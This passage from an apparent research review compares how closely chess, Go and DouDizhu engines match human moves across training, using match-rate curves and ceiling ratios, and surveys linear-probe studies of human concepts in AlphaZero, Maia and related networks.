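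The depth-limited versions of Stockfish differed far less from one another. For players rated 1900, Stockfish matched 39.1% of moves at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, 39.8% at depth 9, and 41.1% at depth 15. Raising the depth from 1 to 5 made it stronger and less like people. The middle versions of Leela fall within Stockfish's overall range of 33% to 41%, and only the strongest version in the table is clearly above it.

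McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often Leela and Maia chose the same move in positions from all nine test sets. The weakest Leela agreed with the Maia model of 1100-rated players in 32% of positions and with the model of 1900-rated players in 28%. For the strongest Leela, the figures were 57% and 63%. An engine that was simply getting better at chess would also move closer to both models and end up nearer the stronger one.

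These measurements are from 2020 and cover a single generation of networks. Leela's curve could level off or fall at higher strength, and the players in these tests are too weak to show whether Leela would still match grandmasters' moves.

### A curve that falls

The clearest fall in agreement with human moves comes from DouDizhu, a three-player card game popular in China. Two Peasants play as a team against a Landlord, and the side whose player first gets rid of all their cards wins. In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play it by self-play from scratch. The network estimates the eventual result of each legal play, and the program makes the play with the highest estimate, without any search. Training took 30 days on one server.

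"DouZero: Mastering DouDizhu with Self-Play Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses 226,230 games by players in the highest league of a DouDizhu app as its human comparison. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate those players, and it matched 84.2% of the human plays on average across the three seats. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they kept whichever version scored best on the validation data.

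DouZero's rate of matching human moves rose for the first five days and then fell "dramatically", according to Zha and colleagues. Meanwhile, its average points per game against the imitating network kept improving. They suggest that the program had found strong strategies that people do not easily discover.

DouZero overtook the imitating network on points after two days, and its play kept becoming more humanlike for about three more days. It did not overtake DeltaDou, an older program that had played on a par with top human players, until about day ten, after the match rate had begun to fall. The date of the peak in the match rate is approximate, because Zha and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to scattered data points.

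Training conditions could also explain some of the fall, but DouZero's results in games with bidding make this less convincing. In a real game, players bid to be Landlord based on their cards, so human Landlords tend to hold strong hands. DouZero trained on random deals without bidding, so it may have become specialised in hands that differ from those in the human data. However, when Zha and colleagues added bidding to their tests, DouZero still beat both DeltaDou and the imitating network, so it also played well on the kind of hands that bidding produces.

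### Why the curves differ

Leela's match rate rose with every step in strength, ELF OpenGo's levelled off, and DouZero's fell. Part of the difference comes from how much of each run the researchers measured. The Leela series starts near random play, where almost any learning makes a program's moves more like people's. Zha and colleagues would also have reported a rising match rate for DouZero if they had stopped after five days.

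The match rate also depends on the human players' skill. Because an improving engine stops making weak players' errors, its match rate should start to fall earlier on a test set of weak players than on one of professionals. In the Leela results, the rating of the players each version matched best rose from 1100 to 1900 as the versions got stronger.

Match rates from different games are not directly comparable, because the number of options differs between games. The imitating network's 84.2% in DouDizhu is far above the 50 to 60% that human-trained networks reach in chess and Go. One likely reason is that a DouDizhu player often has few legal plays, since most turns require either passing or beating the previous cards with a higher set of the same kind.

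DouDizhu also gives self-play more freedom to depart from human habits than chess or Go does. In chess and Go, a move that is sound against perfect play is sound against any opponent. DouDizhu's two Peasants, however, have to cooperate without seeing each other's cards. Because their networks train together, they can develop conventions that work between them even if no human partner would follow them. Zha and colleagues show a game in which one Peasant plays a low card so that its partner can win with its last card, which people also do, but nothing in training would prevent less familiar conventions. This may partly explain DouZero's fall, although Zha and colleagues did not test it.

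A comparison with human moves also depends on what the program is trained to maximise. Zha and colleagues trained one version of DouZero to win as often as possible and another to win as many points as possible. A "bomb", usually four cards of the same rank, doubles the points at stake. The first version played bombs aggressively, while the second was cautious with them. They compared the second version with the human games because the app scores by points, so the program and the players had the same goal. Go programs can also have a different goal from human players. AlphaGo Zero gets the same reward for winning by half a point as by thirty, so when it is winning easily, many moves are equally good by that measure, whereas a person may still want to win by more.

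Equally good moves keep even a perfect model of human moves well below 100% accuracy, and they also add noise to the curves. Two checkpoints of equal strength can choose differently among such moves, so the curves can shift even when strength has not changed.

The mix of positions in the test set affects every match-rate curve. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) shows that a network trained on professional games predicted moves more accurately as the opening went on, less accurately in the complex middle game, and more accurately again as the board filled up. The human move was sometimes outside the network's top 40 choices. A test set with more middle-game positions will therefore give the same network a lower match rate.

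### Dividing by the human model's score

Dividing an engine's match rate by that of a human-move model on the same positions removes some of these differences. On players rated 1900, the strongest Leela version matched 46.0% of moves and the best Maia model matched 52.9%:

46.0 / 52.9 = 0.87

Leela therefore reached 87% of the ceiling that Maia provides. The same calculation works wherever both programs have a score on the same test set:

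| Program | Human moves | Its match rate | Human-trained network | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 2700 | Lichess, rated 1400 | 40.2% | 51.8% | 78% |
| Leela 3200 | Lichess, rated 1900 | 46.0% | 52.9% | 87% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | Lichess, rated 1900 | 41.1% | 52.9% | 78% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | professionals | 49.0% | 54.3% | 90% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | professionals | 51.3% | 54.3% | 94% |

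Leela's raw match rate of 46% is 87% of the rate a good human-move model reaches, which suggests that most of the missing agreement is out of reach for that model too. The raw rate alone could be misread as showing that Leela plays like a person less than half the time. Allowing for lucky guesses hardly changes the 87% share. A program choosing at random among about 30 legal moves would match roughly 3% of the time, and subtracting 3 points from both scores gives 86%.

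The 87% share is a ratio of two totals, not the percentage of positions in which Leela and Maia agree. Across all the test sets, the strongest Leela and the Maia model of 1900-rated players chose the same move in 63% of positions. Each matched people in some positions where the other didn't.

The ceiling is also an estimate, and almost certainly too low, because Maia does not predict 1900-rated players as well as possible. A better model of human moves would raise the ceiling and lower Leela's share. AlphaGo Zero's shares of 90% and 94% may be too high for another reason. The human-trained network they are measured against learned from KGS games, and it scored 6 points lower on professionals than on KGS players. A network trained on professional games might have scored higher on professionals, which would lower both shares.

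Leela's 46.0% is not directly comparable to the 57.1% that Monroe and colleagues report for Maia-3, the best human-move model available, because the two figures come from different test sets. Maia-3 was tested on Blitz games played in 2022 by players of many different ratings, while Leela was tested on games from December 2019 between players rated around 1900, which also included slower formats. Dividing Leela's figure by Maia-3's gives 81%, but some of the difference between the two reflects how predictable the players in each test set are, rather than anything about Leela.

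The human-trained Go network matched 60.4% of moves in KGS games and 54.3% in professional games. Using the KGS figure instead of the professional one as the ceiling would reduce AlphaGo Zero's share of that ceiling after three days of training from 90% to 81%.

Running Maia-3 on the December 2019 positions, or Leela on the 2022 games, would show Leela's share of the ceiling directly. On the 2022 games, Maia-3 was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the nearest Maia model. If that lead held for players rated 1900, the ceiling would be about 58.4% and Leela's share about 79%. The 2022 comparison probably understates the older Maia model's accuracy, so the true share is likely to be roughly 79% to 87%.

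### Whether half of professional moves are errors

In a post that readers were discussing in March 2018, a blogger named Gavin used AlphaGo Zero's match rate to argue that a top professional makes a suboptimal move at least half the time. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person, and it would choose a different move from a top professional about half the time. He extended the argument to other fields, reasoning that Go has few rules and gives quick, clear feedback, so people should have mastered it relatively well, and experts in messier fields should be making suboptimal decisions at least as often.

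If the engine always picks one of the best moves, the human error rate is at most the disagreement rate, not at least that rate as the argument claims. Every human error is then a disagreement with the engine, but a disagreement may only mean that the human chose another move that was just as good. The real error rate could therefore be far lower than the disagreement rate.

Suppose a professional and an engine each choose a move in 100 positions. Forty of the positions have one best move, and the professional finds it in 30 of them. The other 60 have three equally good moves. The professional always plays one of the three, but it matches the engine's choice in only 20 positions. The two agree in 30 + 20 = 50 positions, so the disagreement rate is 50%, although the professional made only 10 errors.

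AlphaGo Zero is far beyond human level when it uses search, but the match rates of 49.0% and 51.3% come from its network alone. Without search, the final network rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015. At that strength, some of its disagreements with the professionals are probably its own mistakes. It will also sometimes make the same mistake as the professional, which counts as a match.

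A disagreement rate near half is not unique to superhuman programs. The human-trained network disagreed with the same professionals in 45.7% of positions, 5.3 points less than AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. The 6-dan player tested by Maddison and colleagues also failed to predict about half of the moves in their small sample. If disagreement were evidence of error, any strong player trying to predict another's moves would appear to make many errors.

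Gavin also pointed out that his argument treats the moves of a game as independent. A professional may choose a move because it fits a plan, and the next moves then depend on it. An engine that would have chosen a different plan may disagree with several moves in a row because of that one decision. One reader, Luke, added that people also play for enjoyment. Gavin agreed that players can have several goals but doubted that this explained much of the gap.

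His conclusion could still be partly true. AlphaGo Zero's advantage with search must come from some human moves being worse than the alternatives, and there may be many such moves. To count them, a researcher could have a strong engine search the positions after the professional's move and after its own preferred move, then compare the chances of winning. The count would depend on how large a loss in winning chance qualifies. Few professional moves would probably meet McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's threshold for a blunder, a loss of 10 percentage points. If any loss counts, the total could be large, but it would include differences too small for the engine to measure reliably.

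### Stronger or less humanlike

The same evaluations can show why a match rate changes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg grouped positions by difficulty and by the quality of the human move. They measured difficulty by the gap in winning chances between the best and second-best moves. A large gap means there is only one good move. They measured quality by how much the human move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. For both measures, they ran Stockfish to depth 15 and used the results of real games to convert its scores into winning chances.

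Maia's lead over Leela was about the same whether the gap was large or small. Maia predicted both good human moves and blunders better than Leela did, so Leela's lower match rate isn't only due to avoiding human errors.

The constant lead across levels of difficulty could have different causes at each end of the difficulty range. If there is only one good move and a strong engine doesn't match the human, the human most likely missed it. If there are several good moves, both may have chosen good but different ones. Combining the two splits separates these cases.

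In an invented example with three groups of positions, an early checkpoint has a match rate of 52.5%. Two later checkpoints, X and Y, from different training runs, have both fallen to 49%.

| Positions | Share of the test set | Early checkpoint | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good move, and the human found it | 30% | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Several good moves, and the human played one | 50% | 45% | 45% | 37% |
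| The human made an error | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| All positions | 100% | 52.5% | 49% | 49% |

X is stronger and no less humanlike in the positions where people play well. Its match rate fell because it stopped making human errors. Y also avoids most errors, but where several moves are good, it now chooses the human's move less often. In those positions, an engine can move away from human play without getting weaker. A reader who saw only the bottom row could not tell X and Y apart.

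The middle group needs one more check, because Y may just be choosing other moves that people like. The probabilities that a human-move model gives to Y's new moves can show whether it is. Calculating these probabilities for each checkpoint also shows when moves that people rarely play began to appear.

The result depends on the program that judges the moves. The 2020 Stockfish at depth 15 was good enough to find the blunders of club players, but it may not search far enough to find why a much stronger engine prefers a move, and would then label a good human move an error or the reverse. Using the engine under study as the judge is worse, since it will usually rate its own choices best. A strong engine from a different project, searching much longer than the checkpoints do, avoids both problems. Each position should also stay in the same group for every checkpoint, because relabeling positions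 can change a group's match rate by changing which positions are in it.

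## Probing an engine's network for human concepts

A match rate doesn't show whether an engine and a person choose the same move for similar reasons. An engine could match a grandmaster's move without representing anything a grandmaster would call king safety, or play a surprising move after weighing the usual considerations slightly differently. Researchers look for human concepts inside the network with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

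### Fitting a linear probe

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to follow AlphaZero's network through its training. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. The method has five steps.

1. Define the concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. "Pawn difference" returns a whole number, and a mobility score can take any value.
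2. Collect a large set of positions and compute the concept for each one.
3. Run the positions through the network at one checkpoint and record the activations after one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the concept from those activations, using only some of the positions.
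5. Test the model on positions it has not seen, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer and checkpoint.

The probe's estimate is a weighted sum of the activations z, plus a constant b:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

If c is the true value of the concept, the fitting chooses the weights and the constant to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of (c − g(z))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

For a yes-or-no concept, the sum also passes through a function that turns it into a probability. The network's parameters stay fixed. The λ term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. Without such a limit, a probe with 16,384 inputs might fit its training positions by chance or compute the concept itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

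Take material difference as an example, with the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the fitted probe is g = 2z₁ − z₂, with no weight on z₃. On four invented test positions it gives:

| Position | True difference | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Probe's estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +2.5 | 0.25 |
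| B | +1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +1.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 | −3.5 | 0.25 |

The usual score is r², which compares the probe's errors with those from always guessing the average. The average here is 0, so always guessing it gives squared errors of 9 + 1 + 0 + 16 = 26. The probe's squared errors add up to 0.75, so r² = 1 − 0.75/26 = 0.97. A perfect probe scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues similarly rescaled accuracy so that 50% correct counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

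### Why a probe needs controls

An r² of 0.97 for material difference would not show that training had taught the network anything about material. The network's input is a set of zeros and ones that mark which piece stands on which square. Material difference is a weighted sum of those numbers, so a linear model with no limit on its weights could compute it exactly from the input alone.

The λ term changes this, because reading the difference between the two players' piece counts from the raw board takes weights on hundreds of inputs. A longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that probes could read one player's piece count at every layer and every stage of training, even from the input. They could read the difference only after training, and more accurately in deeper layers. This may be partly because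 one player's count falls a long way during a game, so even a rough estimate gets a good r², whereas the difference usually stays close to zero. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network encodes the difference in relatively few activations.

A network cannot add information about a position beyond what the board contains. It can only make that information easier to extract, which is what a probe measures. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared every score with three controls. The first fitted the probe to the raw board. The second fitted it to the network before training, because even random layers can make some concepts easier to read by mixing the input. The third trained the probe to predict random numbers instead of a concept. This control scored zero everywhere, so the probes were not simply memorising.

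### What the probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps. They randomly selected 100,000 games from the ChessBase archive of human games, removed duplicate positions, and drew 100,000 positions for fitting each probe and 30,000 for testing it. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the positive and negative examples, which left some rarer concepts with fewer positions, but always at least 50,363. Because they sampled positions rather than whole games, positions from one game can appear in both the training and test sets, which may raise the scores slightly. All the positions come from human play, so the results describe how AlphaZero's network represents the kind of position that people reach.

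McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 of the concepts themselves, including forks, pins, contested files and features of the pawn structure. The rest were parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version with expert-written scoring. They chose that version to relate their findings to an earlier analysis of AlphaZero's play. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) explains what the terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation compute. Mobility is based on the number of safe squares each piece can move to. Space estimates how much of the centre is secure for a player's own pieces. Threats includes attacks on the opponent's weak squares, and imbalance gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, most notably the bishop pair.

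For each concept, McGrath and colleagues drew what they call a what-when-where plot, with the training step on one axis, the layer on another, and the probe's score as the height. In many of the plots, the score is low for the raw board and for the untrained network, and stays low until about 32,000 steps. After that, it rises quickly over the first layers and levels off by about the tenth. AlphaZero's choice of openings also changed rapidly at around 32,000 steps. A second training run from a different random start produced very similar plots.

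The plots of individual concepts differ in informative ways:

| Concept | What happens to the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | Very low at first, rises after 16,000 steps, levels off at 128,000 |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Rises all the way through the trained network |
| Stockfish 8's threats | Rises during training, then falls |
| Stockfish 8's material score | Falls in the later layers after 100,000 steps |
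| Stockfish 8's imbalance | Readable from early layers but not from the last |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low throughout |

Stockfish's total score is the most important of these, because it sums up the expert-written evaluation in one number. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe at the tenth layer accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation in this score (r² above 0.75). The r² doesn't peak and then fall, so by this measure AlphaZero's network never moved away from the expert-written evaluation during a million steps of training, although it never matched it completely.

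McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe's estimate was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for some of the upcoming moves itself. The rising score for mate threats supports this, since detecting one requires working out the opponent's next move.

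The concepts that were hard to decode mostly involved pawns, which may reflect the method more than the network. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe limited to a few activations may miss much of the information about them.

Stockfish 8's threats score is the clearest case of a concept that became less decodable as AlphaZero got stronger. Probes for more specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the queen, worked well, so the network evidently represents threats of some kind. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it may value them differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information in a way a sparse linear probe can't recover. Only the first would be a real difference of judgement, and it would be a difference from Stockfish 8's formula, not necessarily from a grandmaster's view of the same position.

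### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

The main objection to probing is that a concept can be decodable from a network that doesn't use it. A probe for the bishop pair, for instance, might succeed by reading the total number of knights and bishops, since players with more of them are more likely to have both bishops. McGrath and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. They also cannot easily change one concept and keep everything else the same. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, removing the possibility of capturing the queen changes several other facts about the position.

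They took one step towards the question of use by relating concepts to the value network's estimate. They fitted a formula that predicts this estimate, v, from a list of concept values:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, after 128,000 steps the piece weights settled near the values in chess books.

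Among six of Stockfish's broader terms, material and space were the first to get weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. Imbalance never mattered much, which is consistent with the probes failing to read it from the last layer. In the 2021 version, however, material comes into use at 16,000 steps, and space appears late and has a small weight, so the order of the first concepts is uncertain. In both versions, material comes early and king safety, threats and mobility come later.

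This analysis is still correlational, because a formula can predict the value network's estimate without computing it the same way. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured the importance of concepts by removing them from the training data. They used the network in Stockfish 15.1, which is small enough to retrain repeatedly on one graphics card. They trained it once on a full set of positions generated by Leela, then once more for each of six concepts, leaving out every position where that concept was present. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the one trained on the full set.

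| Concept left out of training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. The order of the others mostly agrees with chess books, which value the bishop pair highly and the knight pair much less.

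Probe accuracy only partly matched this ranking. It was almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much. The correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo lost was 0.69. With only six concepts, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the link could be weak or even absent.

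Comparing the network with an untrained one, as McGrath and colleagues did, didn't help here, and the correlation was 0.64. Comparing it with a network that had never trained on the concept raised the correlation to 0.83, or 0.92 when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. For the less important concepts, probe accuracy stayed about the same even when the network had never seen a position containing them, so a probe can decode a concept that played no part in training.

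Leaving out positions also removes whatever else those positions had in common, as Pálsson and Björnsson point out. And the Elo lost measures how much weaker a network is when it has had no examples of a concept, which is not quite the same as how much the finished network relies on that concept. But their test does measure playing strength, which no probe score does.

A low probe score can be misleading too. Pálsson and Björnsson trained another network to compress a position into 32 numbers and rebuild it almost perfectly from them. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at reading from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt board showed that the information was still there. A neural-network probe detected the queen more accurately. The falling scores for threats and material in AlphaZero could have the same cause.

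### Networks that learned from human games

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies the probing methods used on superhuman engines to networks that imitate human players of different skill levels. Human concepts could be decoded from these networks too, and for many concepts, decodability rose with the skill level the network imitated. Simple concepts were easiest to decode in early layers, while complex ones emerged in deeper layers.

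Probing these networks can only suggest, as a hypothesis, that stronger players have more chess concepts or clearer ones, because the networks learned from people's moves and not from their thoughts. A second study, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), probed Maia-2 for 172 concepts at 11 settings of its rating input, using more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest setting and the best move at higher ones. Average probe accuracy was 96.0% after the first of the network's two main blocks and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across the settings, and probes fitted at one setting also worked well at the others, which gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis.

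The two results don't necessarily conflict. If the first study used a separate network for each skill level, as the original Maia did, a network trained only on weak players' moves would have benefited less from representing ideas those players ignore. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict players at every level, so it needs those concepts to predict the stronger ones. Accuracy of 96% also leaves little room for differences to appear.

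Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the network used the information the probes had detected. They froze all of Maia-2 except its last layer, which turns activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each concept, they retrained a separate copy of that layer to choose the best move. With Maia-2 set to imitate players rated below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the information needed to find the best move must already have been in the frozen layers, even though Maia-2 had usually predicted a worse one.

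In another test they changed the activations directly, strengthening internal features related to the concept that mattered in the position, without retraining Maia-2. The share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. This is better evidence that the features affect the choice of move, because the two conditions differed only in which features were strengthened. Probe accuracy hardly changed.

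At low ratings, then, Maia-2 represents a concept but largely doesn't use it when choosing a move. Two systems can also have nearly identical probe scores and play very differently, as Maia-2 does when set to 1100 and to 2000. The skill setting may instead change how the network processes the position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) kept every weight of Maia-3 fixed and changed only the skill level input. Higher skill made the network rely on deeper attention layers, the layers that combine information from different squares. The paper compares this with evidence that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

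These studies suggest that a human-trained network is a better baseline for self-play engines than zero or an untrained network. A researcher could fit the same probes to a self-play network and a human-trained network of the same design, using the same positions. If king safety were much easier to read from the human-trained network, that difference would be more meaningful than either score alone.

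### Unfamiliar starting positions

A probe might also succeed because a network recognises familiar arrangements of pieces rather than a general concept. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back rank so that memorised openings are no use. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts such as centre control and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The network was a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960. It is not a self-play engine like AlphaZero.

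They fitted three kinds of probe to positions from ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960. Accuracy fell for every concept with every kind of probe. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in the paper's results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, with only four of the 18 above 10 points. Recognition of knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best kind of probe, while one probe for centre control lost only 1.5 points. If each test used all 240 positions, a difference that small is well within sampling error.

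Lomasov and colleagues read the drop as a sign that the network matches memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. But the probes, like the network, had learned from ordinary positions. A probe fitted to knights on their usual outposts may have relied on activations tied to those squares, and would then do worse in Chess960 even if the network handled outposts in general well. Fitting probes to Chess960 positions alone would separate the two explanations, but those probes often scored even lower, perhaps because 240 positions are too few to fit a good probe.

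They also found that accuracy was highest in the early layers, often 80 to 85%, and usually fell to between 50 and 65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers. This compares layers of one finished network, not weaker and stronger checkpoints, so it doesn't support their description of the network becoming less humanlike as it becomes more capable. Late layers have to produce a move, and the network may no longer need to keep a concept such as "knight outpost" in readable form once it has taken it into account. A neural-network probe also lost accuracy in the late layers, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that the information was merely harder to read, because that probe performed worst of the three even in the early layers.

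### Hex and Go

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. They combined probes with behavioural tests of the program's play, which give more direct evidence of whether it uses a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson summarise the results as showing that the program's search found concepts during self-play before the network learned to encode them. This order is expected, since the policy network learns to imitate the search. Probing the network at an early checkpoint can therefore miss a concept that already affects the engine's moves through search.

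Lovering and colleagues also found that the middle layers of the Hex network encode long-term planning and the final layers encode short-term planning in the endgame. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, Tomlin and colleagues used keywords from commentaries on Go games as concepts. Probes detected these best in later layers, and simple patterns of stones best in earlier ones. Small research groups can use the method too, since *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) provides open code for training self-play agents on chess boards of different sizes and probing them as they learn.

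### How much human concepts say about humanlikeness

AlphaZero trained without human games, yet concepts like king safety became much easier to read from its network during training. This is good evidence that such concepts reflect something about chess itself, and not only human tradition. A concept is stronger evidence that a network is humanlike the more easily the network could have done without it. Any program that plays legal chess well has to register whether its king is in check, so finding that concept in a network is almost no evidence that the network resembles a person. Mobility is a better test, because the rules don't require a player to think in those terms.

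A probe's score also depends on how the concept is defined. Stockfish 8 calculates king safety with a formula that programmers tuned to make an engine win, and a grandmaster would disagree with it in many positions. For king safety, the score measures agreement with that formula, so it could fall late in training either because the network is moving away from human judgement or because it no longer makes the formula's mistakes.

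Probes also detect only the concepts that someone has thought to define. Two networks that both represent every concept McGrath and colleagues tested could have identical probe scores, even if one of them also represents a thousand ideas no player has named. This matters for AlphaZero because the scores for most concepts stop rising by the middle of the network, and what the later layers compute is largely unknown. McGrath and colleagues tried breaking the activations into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance, but could not explain most of the patterns from the later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

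## Comparing what engines and people learn first, late or never

Probes show when a concept becomes detectable inside a network. Researchers can also find when an engine acquires a skill by testing successive checkpoints on positions that require it. They can then compare the order in which engines and people learn these skills.

### Lining up two learning orders

1. Choose the skills before looking at the engine, and give each one a test, such as a set of positions with known answers or a sequence of moves to look for in game records.
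2. Run the tests on every checkpoint and date each skill by one fixed rule.
3. Write down the order in which people acquire the same skills.
4. Compare the two orders, not the dates.

The point in training when an engine learns something has no human equivalent. Tian and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo needs orders of magnitude more games than a professional to reach the same level.

The third step requires choosing whether to compare the engine with the order in which teachers present the game to students or the order in which its theory developed over centuries. An engine might follow one and not the other.

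A simple measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of skills:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose teachers introduce five Go skills in this order: capturing stones, ladders, life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture for good), territory, and standard corner sequences. An engine learns them in the same order except that ladders come last. Of the ten pairs of skills, three are in the opposite order, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Without ladders on the list, τ would be 1. One unusual skill can change the result this much, so the list of skills has to be chosen before the orders are compared.

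The dating rule matters almost as much. An engine may play an opening once by accident long before it prefers that opening to others.

### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero

A joseki is a sequence of moves in one corner of the Go board that players consider fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues recorded when each of five joseki common in professional play first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games during its three-day run, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same. They also recorded which corner sequence it played most often at different stages.

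After 10 hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it favoured the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone inside the opponent's corner, on the third line from each edge. Professionals also play this invasion, but the program later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

An engine's repeated preference for a sequence is better evidence that it has learned it than the sequence's first appearance. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each self-play game partly at random, and each round of self-play had 25,000 games with four corners each, so a short corner sequence could appear by chance.

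After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version that beat Lee Sedol, and at 47 hours it still favoured a sequence from the professional repertoire. In this case the program departed from human practice after it had passed the best human players, which resembles the late fall in DouZero's match rate. However, this evidence comes from a single run and a handful of sequences.

The sample games that Silver and colleagues published roughly follow a human student's progress. At 3 hours of training the engine plays greedily for captures, like a beginner, and at 70 hours it plays a game with several battles at once that ends in a half-point win. There is only one game per stage, so these are illustrations rather than measurements. The clear exception is ladders, which the engine learned later than a student would, though Silver and colleagues don't give the hour.

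### A hundred ladders

A ladder starts when a group of stones has only one liberty (an empty neighbouring point) left. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the defender must extend again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The group escapes if it runs into another of the defender's stones, but the attacker captures it if it reaches the edge first.

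Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on ladders throughout its training. They collected 100 games with ladders from a server where Go programs, including their prototype, played each other. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder. They rotated and reflected these to make 800 test positions, though only 100 are independent.

The rate of mistakes never reached zero during training. It tended to fall while the learning rate (the size of each update to the network) stayed constant, rise after each cut, and then fall again. Searching 6,400 simulated lines instead of 1,600 reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them.

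The positions come from computer games, and Tian and colleagues call them difficult, so the error rate doesn't apply to ordinary ladders. Tian and colleagues report no score for human beginners on the same positions. Their statement that beginners understand ladders after a few examples reflects common experience among Go players, not a test result.

The prototype engine won 20 games against top professionals despite its weakness in ladders. Its estimate of its chances sometimes dropped suddenly during these games, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses that include ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

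### Why a ladder is hard for the network and easy for a beginner

AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo use convolutional networks. Each layer computes a new value for every point on the board from that point and its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one line per layer. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 such layers before its outputs, enough for information to cross a 19-line board. But to handle ladders correctly, the network also has to combine what happens locally with whether a stone a dozen lines away lies exactly on the ladder's path, for every starting point and direction.

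McGrath and colleagues observed the same limit in chess. In the first block of AlphaZero's network, they found a pattern that marks diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later blocks, but this delay matters little in chess because the board is only eight squares wide.

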